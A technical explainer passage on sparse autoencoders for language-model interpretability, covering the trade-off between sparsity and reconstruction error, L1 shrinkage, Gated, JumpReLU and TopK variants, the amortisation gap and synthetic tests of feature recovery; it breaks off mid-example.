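# Sparsity against reconstruction in sparse autoencoders, and what the reconstruction error leaves out

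## What a sparse autoencoder keeps and what it discards

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. Many of these directions have a meaning that a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The sum only approximates the original state, and the approximation usually gets worse as the sum uses fewer directions. The difference between the original state and the sum is the reconstruction error, which may contain information that the larger network uses.

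SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations. The idea comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists applied to natural images in the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply it to language models. Within a year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). But in two large evaluations in 2025, simpler methods did better than SAEs both at detecting a given concept in text and at steering a model towards one. Peng, Movva and colleagues, who discuss these results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), still recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody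 specified in advance. They attribute the poor detection results partly to reconstruction error, because a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the state it approximates.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called the activation, written x. Much SAE work concerns the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) reads from and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream after a given layer as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added up to that point. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through these residual stream vectors.

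The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's parameters to match, and have the same model. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. Under what Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each concept is present in the input.

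An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained a toy model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent from four inputs in five), it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. With superposition, a readout along one direction also picks up some signal from neighbouring directions.

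Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t for that feature and −t/2 for each of the others. A rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings, so the recovery is exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Packing features this way works only when few of them are active together.

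No one has proven that large language models store their features this way. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts for other reasons, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. It is therefore useful to distinguish true features from SAE features. A true feature is a variable that the network represents, and researchers know the true features for certain only in synthetic data. An SAE feature is one direction in a trained dictionary, together with its coefficient on a given input. Researchers who use SAEs hope that these features match the true ones.

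### The autoencoder and its error term

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activation x, subtracts a bias vector b, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights, adds a second bias and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The encoder produces one coefficient per dictionary entry, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient fᵢ(x) by its direction vᵢ, sums the products and adds back the bias to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared distance between the activation x and x̂ while keeping the coefficients sparse, through either a penalty on their size or a cap on how many may be active. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave their SAEs 64 directions per dimension, so each dictionary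 for the 512-dimensional residual stream of the small model Pythia-70M had 32,768 entries.

They write the relation between the activation and its reconstruction as an identity:

x = x̂ + ε(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here ε(x) is the reconstruction error, a vector of the same dimension as x. Because ε(x) is defined as x minus x̂, the equation holds exactly on every input for any SAE, even one with random weights, so it is no evidence that the dictionary is right. x̂ comes with a list of directions and coefficients that a person can inspect, while ε(x) has no dictionary or model of its own.

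The reconstruction error can combine what the dictionary has no direction for with what it has a direction for but underestimates. As a made-up example in three dimensions, let x = (2, 1, 0.5), and let the SAE have directions along the first two axes, with coefficients 1.8 and 0.9 and no bias. The reconstruction is (1.8, 0.9, 0) and the error is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). The 0.5 is left over because the dictionary has no direction along the third axis, and the 0.2 and 0.1 are left over because the coefficients on the first two are too low. In a real model nobody knows the correct axes, so the error vector alone doesn't show which part of it comes from which source.

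In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) borrow the term "dark matter" from astronomy for this unexplained remainder. It is often not small. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance in x. The language model's next layer receives x whole, and nothing in the architecture distinguishes the reconstruction from the error.

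### Four measurements

**L0** measures sparsity as the average number of SAE features with a nonzero coefficient per token. An SAE with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50 describes a typical token with 50 numbers and leaves the rest at zero. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, gives the usual L0 range as 20 to 200, where earlier work found the most interpretable features.

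The other three measure fidelity. The **fraction of variance unexplained** (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, which is the error from always guessing the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean and the squared error averages 5, the FVU is 0.10. The FVU weights each direction by its variance, which need not match the direction's effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite work by Braun and others in which an SAE at one site assigned 593 features to the direction of highest variance, although changing the activation along that direction had practically no effect on the output beyond the first token.

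**Loss recovered** therefore looks at the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model three times: as it is, with x̂ in place of x, and with x set to zero. Each run has a cross-entropy loss H, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. The score is

(H with x̂ − H with zero) / (H original − H with zero)

With losses of 3.0 for the original, 3.45 for the reconstruction and 12.0 for the zeroed activation, the fraction of loss recovered is 8.55/9, or 0.95. This score is high even though a rise of 0.45 in the loss means that the probability on the correct token has fallen by about a third (in the geometric mean). Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues report that substituting their largest SAE's reconstruction into GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by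 this measure, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Some researchers replace x with its average instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores from the two baselines are not comparable.

**KL divergence** compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after a change. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one. If the model gave two candidate tokens 90% and 10%, and after the substitution gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Zero means no change. KL divergence reflects shifts in either direction, whereas average loss can stay level if gains on some tokens offset losses on others. Benchmarks often rescale it. The version in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*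 (2026) is one minus the ratio of the divergence under the reconstruction to the divergence under a zeroed activation, so it has the same generous baseline.

### Why researchers want both sparsity and fidelity

Sparsity makes a description easier to read, since a person can go through fifty named coefficients for one token but not thousands. Peng and colleagues add the intuition that a large collection of text spans many concepts while any single passage contains few, so a good description of one passage should be short. Fidelity matters because the model computes with x, so an account of x̂ is an account of the model only to the extent that x̂ and x agree in the respects that matter.

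Perfect reconstruction is easy to achieve without sparsity. A dictionary can have two entries for each coordinate of x, one pointing along the axis and one against it. The ReLU sends the positive part of the coordinate to one entry and the negative part to the other, and the decoder recombines them. For a 512-dimensional activation, this takes only 1,024 features and gives an FVU of zero, a loss recovered of 1, a KL divergence of zero and an L0 of about 512. But reading the coefficients is the same as reading the raw activation, so they add no insight. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE without a sparsity term could reproduce its input in this way, without disentangling any features. At the other extreme, an SAE with an L0 of zero returns the bias b for every input. Its reconstruction is best when b is the mean activation, which gives an FVU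 of 1.

An SAE can fail even if it is sparse and reconstructs activations well. A dictionary of unlimited size could have one entry for every possible activation. Each token would then need only one active feature, and the reconstruction would be perfect. Gao and colleagues call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and Karvonen and colleagues use the same thought experiment to argue that a good balance of sparsity and fidelity is necessary but not sufficient.

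*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The constrained SAEs closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes beat them, on cross-entropy loss and KL divergence after x̂ was substituted for x. A good fidelity score therefore shows that x̂ is an adequate substitute for x, but does not show whether the individual directions correspond to anything in the model.

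### What a causal claim about a feature requires

Researchers usually want to claim that the model *uses* a feature, not just that the feature tends to be active on a certain kind of text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that supporting this claim requires setting an internal representation to a chosen value, leaving the rest of the computation intact, and comparing the output with what it was before. Training an SAE does not meet this standard. According to the paper, it yields a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well but is not guaranteed to be unique. A written description that predicts when a feature will be active is also only evidence of association.

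Marks and colleagues illustrate the intervention with an example from grammar. The model's input is "The teacher", and the measured output is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The experimenter also runs the model on "The teachers", copies the value of one component from that run into the first, and recomputes the later layers. If the measured output moves from −3 to −1, the effect is 2, which means the odds of "are" against "is" have grown about sevenfold. The experimenter can attribute this change to the component because it was the only one changed directly.

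An experimenter can change an SAE feature's coefficient from fⱼ to fⱼ′ in two ways. One is to edit the coefficient, decode, and replace the original activation with the new reconstruction, x̂ + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)vⱼ. This also removes the reconstruction error ε(x), so a comparison with the untouched model measures the combined effect of two changes. The other is to add the difference to the original activation, giving x + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)vⱼ, which changes only that feature's component and preserves the error.

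Cunningham and colleagues took the second approach. Their model completed sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and they swapped in coefficients from a version of the sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob. They then measured the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions and its predictions on the Vanessa sentence. The lowest divergence they reached was higher for sparser dictionaries, which they attributed to poorer reconstruction. The algebra supports this explanation. Even when every coefficient is swapped, the edited activation is the Vanessa sentence's reconstruction plus the Bob sentence's error, so the divergence would be zero if the two errors were equal.

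Keeping the error in place is cleaner than deleting it, but it still causes problems. In the three-dimensional example above, setting the first coefficient to zero removes 1.8 from the activation and leaves 0.2 of the same direction in the error. If the feature stands for a concept, some of the concept is still there. The error also depends on the input, so a text that lacked the concept would have a different error, and the edited activation may be a combination that no text produces. Every causal claim about an SAE feature depends on holding the rest fixed, but it is unclear what "the rest" includes when part of x has no description.

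## Why sparsity costs accuracy: the mathematics of the penalty

Part of the reconstruction error comes from the way researchers train SAEs. The first SAEs for language models minimised a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared length of the error vector. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter chooses. A larger λ gives a sparser SAE.

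The experimenter wants few active features, and L0 is the number of active features, but a penalty on L0 has no useful gradient. Training uses gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and almost no small change to a parameter alters the number of active features. The L1 penalty has a useful gradient because it falls steadily as a coefficient gets smaller. Its drawback is that it depends on the size of the coefficients as well as on how many there are.

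### The one-feature solution

Suppose an activation consists of a single true feature of strength a, so that x = av, where v has length 1. Suppose also that the dictionary contains v and that the bias is zero. If the SAE outputs the coefficient f, the reconstruction is fv and the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, this value is negative, which the ReLU rules out, and the lowest loss is at f = 0. So in general

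f = max(0, a − λ/2)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a feature of strength 1, with λ = 1, gets a coefficient of 1/2. The loss is the squared error plus the penalty, so the correct coefficient of 1 would give 0 + 1 = 1, and a coefficient of zero would also give 1, but 1/2 gives 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. More data or longer training doesn't help, because the wrong coefficient minimises the loss.

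Under this formula, every feature that stays active gets a coefficient that is too low by λ/2, an effect called shrinkage. Any feature weaker than λ/2 gets a coefficient of zero, so all of it ends up in the reconstruction error. Statisticians know both effects from the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a regression method with the same penalty.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, point out that in this simple case the amount subtracted does not depend on how often the feature occurs. If the feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, p multiplies both terms of the loss and cancels. They divide the squared error by the dimension d of the activation, which changes the amount subtracted to λd/2, or about 0.51 with their settings (d = 512 and λ = 0.002). Values of λ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers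 scale the error the same way.

In a real SAE the directions overlap, so the formula is only approximate, but several works, including *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), confirm the predicted bias by experiment.

### Three features at once

Now let x contain three true features at right angles to each other, with strengths 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3. By Pythagoras, the squared error is the sum of the squared errors along the three directions, so the loss splits into three one-feature problems. With λ = 1, the coefficients are 1.5, 0.3 and 0. The errors are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and their squares add up to 0.59. The squared norm of x is 4 + 0.64 + 0.09 = 4.73, so the squared error is about 12% of the squared norm.

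An SAE that kept the two strongest features at their exact strengths would have an error of 0.09, or about 2%. It would also have two active features, so most of the error under the L1 penalty (0.50 of the 0.59) does not make the description any sparser. Shrinkage also distorts the features' relative strengths. The first is 2.5 times as strong as the second in x but five times as strong in the reconstruction.

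Rescaling the coefficients after training recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In this example, the best single factor is about 1.38, which lowers the error from 12% to 5%. No single factor can lower it to 2%, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from each coefficient, not the same proportion. Rescaling also cannot restore the third feature, because its coefficient is zero.

Wright and Sharkey tried a more flexible version on SAEs for Pythia-70M. They froze the encoder, gave each feature its own scaling factor, and trained these factors and the decoder without a sparsity penalty. The squared error fell by 9% on average, and the damage to the language model's predictions, measured by the rise in perplexity, fell by 24%. When they let the encoder train as well, the number of active features rose sharply. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze an SAE's directions and corrected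 only its coefficients. This removed the shrinkage but explained only a small part of their own method's advantage. They conclude that the penalty also leads to worse encoder and decoder directions, which adjusting the coefficients later cannot repair.

### Why the decoder directions need a fixed length

The derivation assumed that v has length 1. Without a limit on the length of the decoder directions, the L1 penalty would not encourage sparsity. Suppose training halves every coefficient and doubles the length of every decoder direction. Each product fᵢvᵢ stays the same, so the reconstruction and L0 do not change, but the penalty is halved. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the description any sparser.

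The usual solution is to reset every decoder direction to length 1 during training. Another is to multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction, giving λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖vᵢ‖, which stays the same when fᵢ shrinks and ‖vᵢ‖ grows by the same factor. Anthropic's interpretability team adopted this version and called it probably the most important change to its training method since 2023. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also report the effect of changing λ for SAEs with 131,072 features on the residual stream of a four-layer model. Raising λ from 2 to 10 lowered L0 from 82 to 9, raised the normalised squared error from 0.10 to 0.25, and lowered the loss recovered from 0.96 to 0.84.

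### Selecting features without shrinking them

The encoder of a standard SAE produces one coefficient for each feature. The feature is active if the coefficient is above zero, and the coefficient's size determines how much of the feature goes into the reconstruction. Sparsity concerns only which features are active, so the L1 penalty on coefficient size is an unwanted side effect. Researchers have found several ways to separate choosing the active features from setting their size.

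**Gated SAEs**, the design of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, compute two numbers per feature. If the first, the gate, is above zero, the feature is active, and the second then serves as its coefficient:

fᵢ = magnitudeᵢ if gateᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The training loss has three terms: the squared error of the reconstruction, an L1 penalty on the positive gate values, and the squared error of a second reconstruction that uses those gate values as coefficients. Without the third term, nothing in the loss would push the gates to open, because a binary gate passes no gradient back from the main reconstruction.

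The two terms on the gates amount to the old L1 loss. In the three-feature example with λ = 1, the gates therefore settle at 1.5, 0.3 and zero or below. The first two features are active, and the magnitudes, which are not penalized, give them their full strengths of 2.0 and 0.8. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the penalty does not affect the dictionary. To save parameters, the gate and the magnitude use the same encoder direction for each feature and differ only in scale and bias. This makes the pair equivalent to a single encoder that applies a threshold.

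**JumpReLU SAEs** apply such a threshold directly. Each feature has a learned threshold θ. Values at or below θ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain why an ordinary ReLU is not enough. The encoder's value for a feature is often slightly positive when the feature is absent, because other directions overlap with the feature's direction. Suppose the value is 1.0 when the feature is present and up to 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU keeps the small positive values. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes them, but also reduces the 1.0 to 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 removes them without changing the 1.0. A ReLU encoder can thus underestimate features even without an L1 penalty.

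JumpReLU SAEs use a penalty of λ for each active feature, whatever its size. In the orthogonal case, keeping a feature of strength a costs λ and saves a² in squared error, so it is worth keeping if a is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.25 the threshold is 0.5, and the SAE keeps 2.0 and 0.8 exactly. (With λ = 1 it would drop the 0.8 too, so λ has a different meaning here than in the L1 loss.)

The missing gradient is still a problem, since a tiny change in θ usually changes nothing for a given activation. *Jumping Ahead* addresses this by averaging over many activations. A few values always lie close to the threshold, and a small rise in θ switches those off. The training procedure uses these borderline cases to estimate how much the squared error would rise, and compares that with the λ saved for each value switched off. The threshold stops moving when the two are equal on average.

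**TopK SAEs** have no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, and the SAE trains on squared error alone. With k = 2, the example again gives 2.0 and 0.8. The experimenter sets L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. But every token gets the same number of features, regardless of how much its activation contains. Gao and colleagues, who brought the method to language models, think this is probably suboptimal.

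**BatchTopK SAEs** relax that restriction by pooling the values from a batch of n tokens and keeping the n × k largest (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*). Suppose a second token has strengths 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and k is 2. TopK keeps two features on each token and leaves a total squared error of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, three from the first token and one from the second, which reduces the total error to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 with the same average L0. Bussmann and colleagues found that on GPT-2 Small, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80.

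After training, BatchTopK switches to one fixed threshold for all features, so that a token's coefficients don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. It estimates this threshold from the smallest values that survived in the training batches. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with a shared threshold. Both designs are in current use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, while Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for the SAELens software, describes JumpReLU as possibly better but harder to train.

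### What the L1 penalty was good for

Dropping the L1 penalty also removes a useful way to choose between exact descriptions of the same vector. Some vectors have several such descriptions in one dictionary, and squared error with a limit on L0 does not distinguish between those within the limit. For example, a vector of length 1 can be described by one feature that points the same way, with a coefficient of 1. It can also be described by two features at 60 degrees to either side of it, each with a coefficient of 1, because their sideways parts cancel. If the budget has room for both features, the TopK objective scores the two descriptions equally. The L1 penalty favours the first, whose coefficients sum to 1 instead of 2. More generally, the coefficients of unit-length directions must sum to at least the length of the vector they build, and they reach that minimum only if all the directions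 point along it.

Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this ambiguity matters in practice in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large values put 70 to 99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction. TopK SAEs trained from different random starting points represent this direction with different sets of features. Delisle and Tan trained five SAEs on GPT-2 and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. On average, only 6.4% of the 50 top-ranked features had a close match in another run. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

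Setting one feature of such a set to zero leaves the sideways parts of the others uncancelled, which can badly damage the model's predictions. The feature then looks causally important, although another training run would not have produced it. Delisle and Tan found that in four models, removing only the sideways part of each top feature's contribution, while keeping its part along the dominant direction, reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage.

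### Why every variant still trades L0 against error

These designs remove the additional error from shrinkage, but the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction remains. For a fixed dictionary, let E(k) be the lowest squared error that any choice of at most k features can reach. Every description with k features is also allowed when the limit is k + 1, so E(k + 1) cannot be greater than E(k). In the three-feature example, the error falls from 15% of the squared norm with one feature to 2% with two and zero with three. λ sets the point on this curve for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and k sets it for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

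A larger dictionary can lower the whole curve, because it may contain a single direction for something that a smaller dictionary needs several to represent. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of TopK SAEs on GPT-4. According to the fit, enlarging the dictionary cannot bring the error below a floor that depends on k, about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse sum of directions describes badly.

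### Three sources of error

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the example activation as 2.0, 0.8 and 0. The third feature may be missing for any of three reasons.

The sparsity constraint may be too strict. In that case, the dictionary contains the direction and the encoder would detect it, but k is 2 or λ is too high. Allowing more active features would solve the problem.

Some of the error may arise because the encoder misses a better description that exists within the budget. Finding the best description for a given dictionary and budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. An SAE encoder computes every coefficient in one pass through a single layer, without searching. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder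 is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best description of every activation.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no encoder of this kind can recover the true features in all cases, even when the activation determines them uniquely. The theorem applies when the activation has fewer dimensions than there are true features and two or more features can be active at once.

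The earlier example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows why. Recovery is exact when only one feature is active. If the first two are both active with strength 1, each reduces the other's reading by 1/2, so the encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. The reconstruction has half the correct length, and the squared error is 25% of the input's squared norm, even though the dictionary is perfect.

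Changing the encoder weights cannot fix this. To measure the first feature correctly when it is active alone, its encoder must output 1 for the first direction, with no added bias. To measure it correctly when a second feature is also active, the encoder must output 0 for each of the other two directions. But the three directions sum to zero, so a linear encoder's outputs for them must also sum to zero, and the required outputs sum to 1. Thresholds don't help either. TopK with k = 2 selects the right two features here but still measures both at 0.5.

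Researchers disagree about whether a stronger encoder would be an improvement. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues credit Bricken and others with the argument that the language model does not perform an iterative search, so it probably doesn't use features that only such a search can find. In the example, a neuron in the next layer that reads along the first direction also gets 0.5. However, O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders with additional layers on GPT-2 activations and found that the resulting features could be more interpretable than those of an ordinary SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave the question open.

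**The dictionary may lack the direction.** The SAE then cannot represent the third feature directly, even with a larger budget or a better encoder. If other entries point partly in its direction, the SAE may combine several to approximate it, which uses up the budget. If none do, the whole feature stays in the error. The training loss does not test for a missing direction. As *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, the aim is to recover the true features, but the loss measures only how well the SAE reconstructs the activation, in which those features are already mixed together.

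Changing one thing at a time partly separates the three. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with a greedy search, which adds features step by step. For descriptions with about 10 features, dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 worked better than those trained at about 10. Training at a low L0 therefore seems to produce a worse dictionary as well as limit each description.

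### Small errors with large effects

So far, the size of the error has meant its squared length. But a causal claim depends on how the error affects the language model's output, and the two measures can differ greatly.

Suppose the three features in the example differ in output sensitivity, which is how much one unit of a feature changes some output, such as the difference between two log probabilities. If the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and 10, the strengths 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3 contribute 1.0, 0.4 and 3.0, which add up to 4.4.

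| Coefficients kept | Share of squared norm lost | Output effect lost (of 4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.3, 0 (L1 penalty, λ = 1) | 12% | 3.5 |
| 2.0, 0.8, 0 (the two strongest) | 2% | 3.0 |
| 2.0, 0, 0.3 (the two with most effect) | 14% | 0.4 |

Keeping the two strongest features loses only 2% of the squared norm but more than two thirds of the effect on the output. Keeping the first and third instead would give seven times the squared error but lose less than a tenth of the effect. Training an SAE on squared error with a limit of two features leads to the first pair, which is worse for explaining the output.

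This happens because the output depends on the direction of the error, which squared error ignores. Let g be the gradient of the output, the vector that lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each coordinate of x. Deleting a small error ε changes the output by about g · ε. The size of this change ranges from zero to the product of the lengths of g and ε, depending on the angle between them. In the example, g has a length of about 10 and the error has a length of 0.3, so the change of 3.0 is almost the largest possible.

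The sensitivities in this example are invented, and it does not show how often real errors are of this kind. On average, squared error is often a fair guide to how much an SAE damages the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, SAEs with larger dictionaries had both lower squared error and lower KL divergence, and that the two were related by a power law. But squared error can be a poor guide even when comparing whole SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried, but damaged the model's predictions less only at the sparsest level.

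Squared error can also be misleading when one direction has most of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance in the activations, an FVU of 0.0004. But nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, which the SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. They leave 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained, and this may include variation that the model depends on.

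One response is to include the error's effect on the output in the training loss. Anthropic's team proposed penalizing the size of g · ε, with the language model's loss as the output, so that an error in a sensitive direction would increase the training loss more than an equally large error elsewhere. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the resulting features seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but the team did not consider the trial conclusive. Braun and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, go further by training SAEs to reproduce the model's output distribution instead of the activation.

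## Experiments where the true features are known

Synthetic data let researchers check whether an SAE has found the true features, which a trade-off curve cannot show. The experimenter chooses a set of directions, decides how often and how strongly each occurs, and adds up the active ones to make artificial activations. The SAE trains only on these sums. The experimenter then compares the SAE's dictionary with the original directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

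Some tasks allow a similar check on real networks. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use spelling in *A is for Absorption*, since a word's first letter is easy to check. They cite earlier work on chess and Othello, where the moves determine the position on the board.

### The refinement test

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in SAEs for language models with a procedure from older work on sparse coding. They used the encoder to select the active features, then held that selection and the decoder fixed while adjusting the active coefficients to minimise the squared error, keeping them non-negative. If an L1 penalty had pushed the coefficients down, this refinement should raise them.

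Refinement raised the coefficients on average in ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. It improved the reconstructions of both but closed only part of the gap between them. Similarly, corrected coefficients had explained only part of the advantage of Gated SAEs.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, repeats the test on synthetic data. The activations come from a small network trained to compress 32 inputs into 8 numbers and reconstruct the inputs from them. Each input is zero 95% of the time and otherwise lies between 0 and 1, and the training loss gives later inputs less weight. The trained network drops the 10 least important inputs and represents the other 22 as directions in the 8-dimensional space. These 22 directions are the true features, and the SAEs tested on recovering them have 128 directions each.

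The audit compared an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE, each with about four active features. Refinement removed 91% of the L1 SAE's squared error and raised its coefficients by 22.5% on average. It removed 65% of the TopK SAE's error but lowered its coefficients by only 0.05% on average. The TopK coefficients were therefore inaccurate too, but without a consistent bias. The amortisation gap could account for these errors, since overlapping directions make the encoder overestimate some coefficients and underestimate others.

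### Lower error with fewer true features

The audit counts a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. For TopK SAEs, averaged over three training runs, recovery and reconstruction moved in opposite directions:

| Active features (k) | Squared error | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
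| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Raising k from 4 to 13 cut the error to about a thirtieth of its earlier value and lost nearly nine tenths of the true features. There are 22 features that each occur 5% of the time, so an average activation contains only 1.1 of them. An SAE that can use 13 directions in an 8-dimensional space can build almost any vector in many ways, so minimizing the error does little to favor the true directions. The L1 SAEs followed the same pattern, although at an L0 of 4.4 they recovered only 77% of the features.

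### Recovered directions without a causal effect

The audit also tested whether the matched SAE features affected the network's output. For each true feature, it generated inputs that contained only that feature, set the coefficient of the best-matching SAE feature to zero, and passed the reconstruction through the rest of the small network. If the match is causally correct, the output for that feature should drop while the other outputs barely change.

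In the first run, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) in the SAE with k = 13 had no effect, because the matched SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present. The same was true of 2 of the 22 matches with k = 4. Most of the 17 cannot have passed the 0.90 threshold, although the paper's abstract says they did, because SAEs with k = 13 recovered only about 11% of the true features. A second run, with stricter control of numerical randomness, gives a fairer comparison. In that run, 3 of 18 recovered features had no effect with k = 13, and again 2 of 22 with k = 4.

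The two failures with k = 4 had cosine similarities above 0.999 in absolute value. Both came from pairs of true features that the small network had stored in opposite directions. In each pair, the same SAE feature was the best match for both members, but it was active for only one because its encoder passes only positive values. The other member counts as recovered only because the audit ignores the sign of the similarity, which is close to −1.

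Setting such a coefficient to zero has no effect on the second member of the pair, but pushing the activation backwards along the same direction raised that member's output 203 times as much as it raised the others on average in one case, and 310 times as much in the other. An SAE direction can therefore be used to change a feature that its coefficient doesn't detect.

The numbers are small, and the second run trained each SAE only once. In a check on GPT-2 Small with 83 hand-written concepts, only 7 met a lower threshold of 0.5, and the SAE feature matched to one of those 7 was never active.

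### When L0 is too low

An SAE can use wrong directions when L0 is high, and when L0 is low, wrong directions can give a lower reconstruction error than the true ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular true features, A and B, each with strength 1. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE has two directions but may use only one per input.

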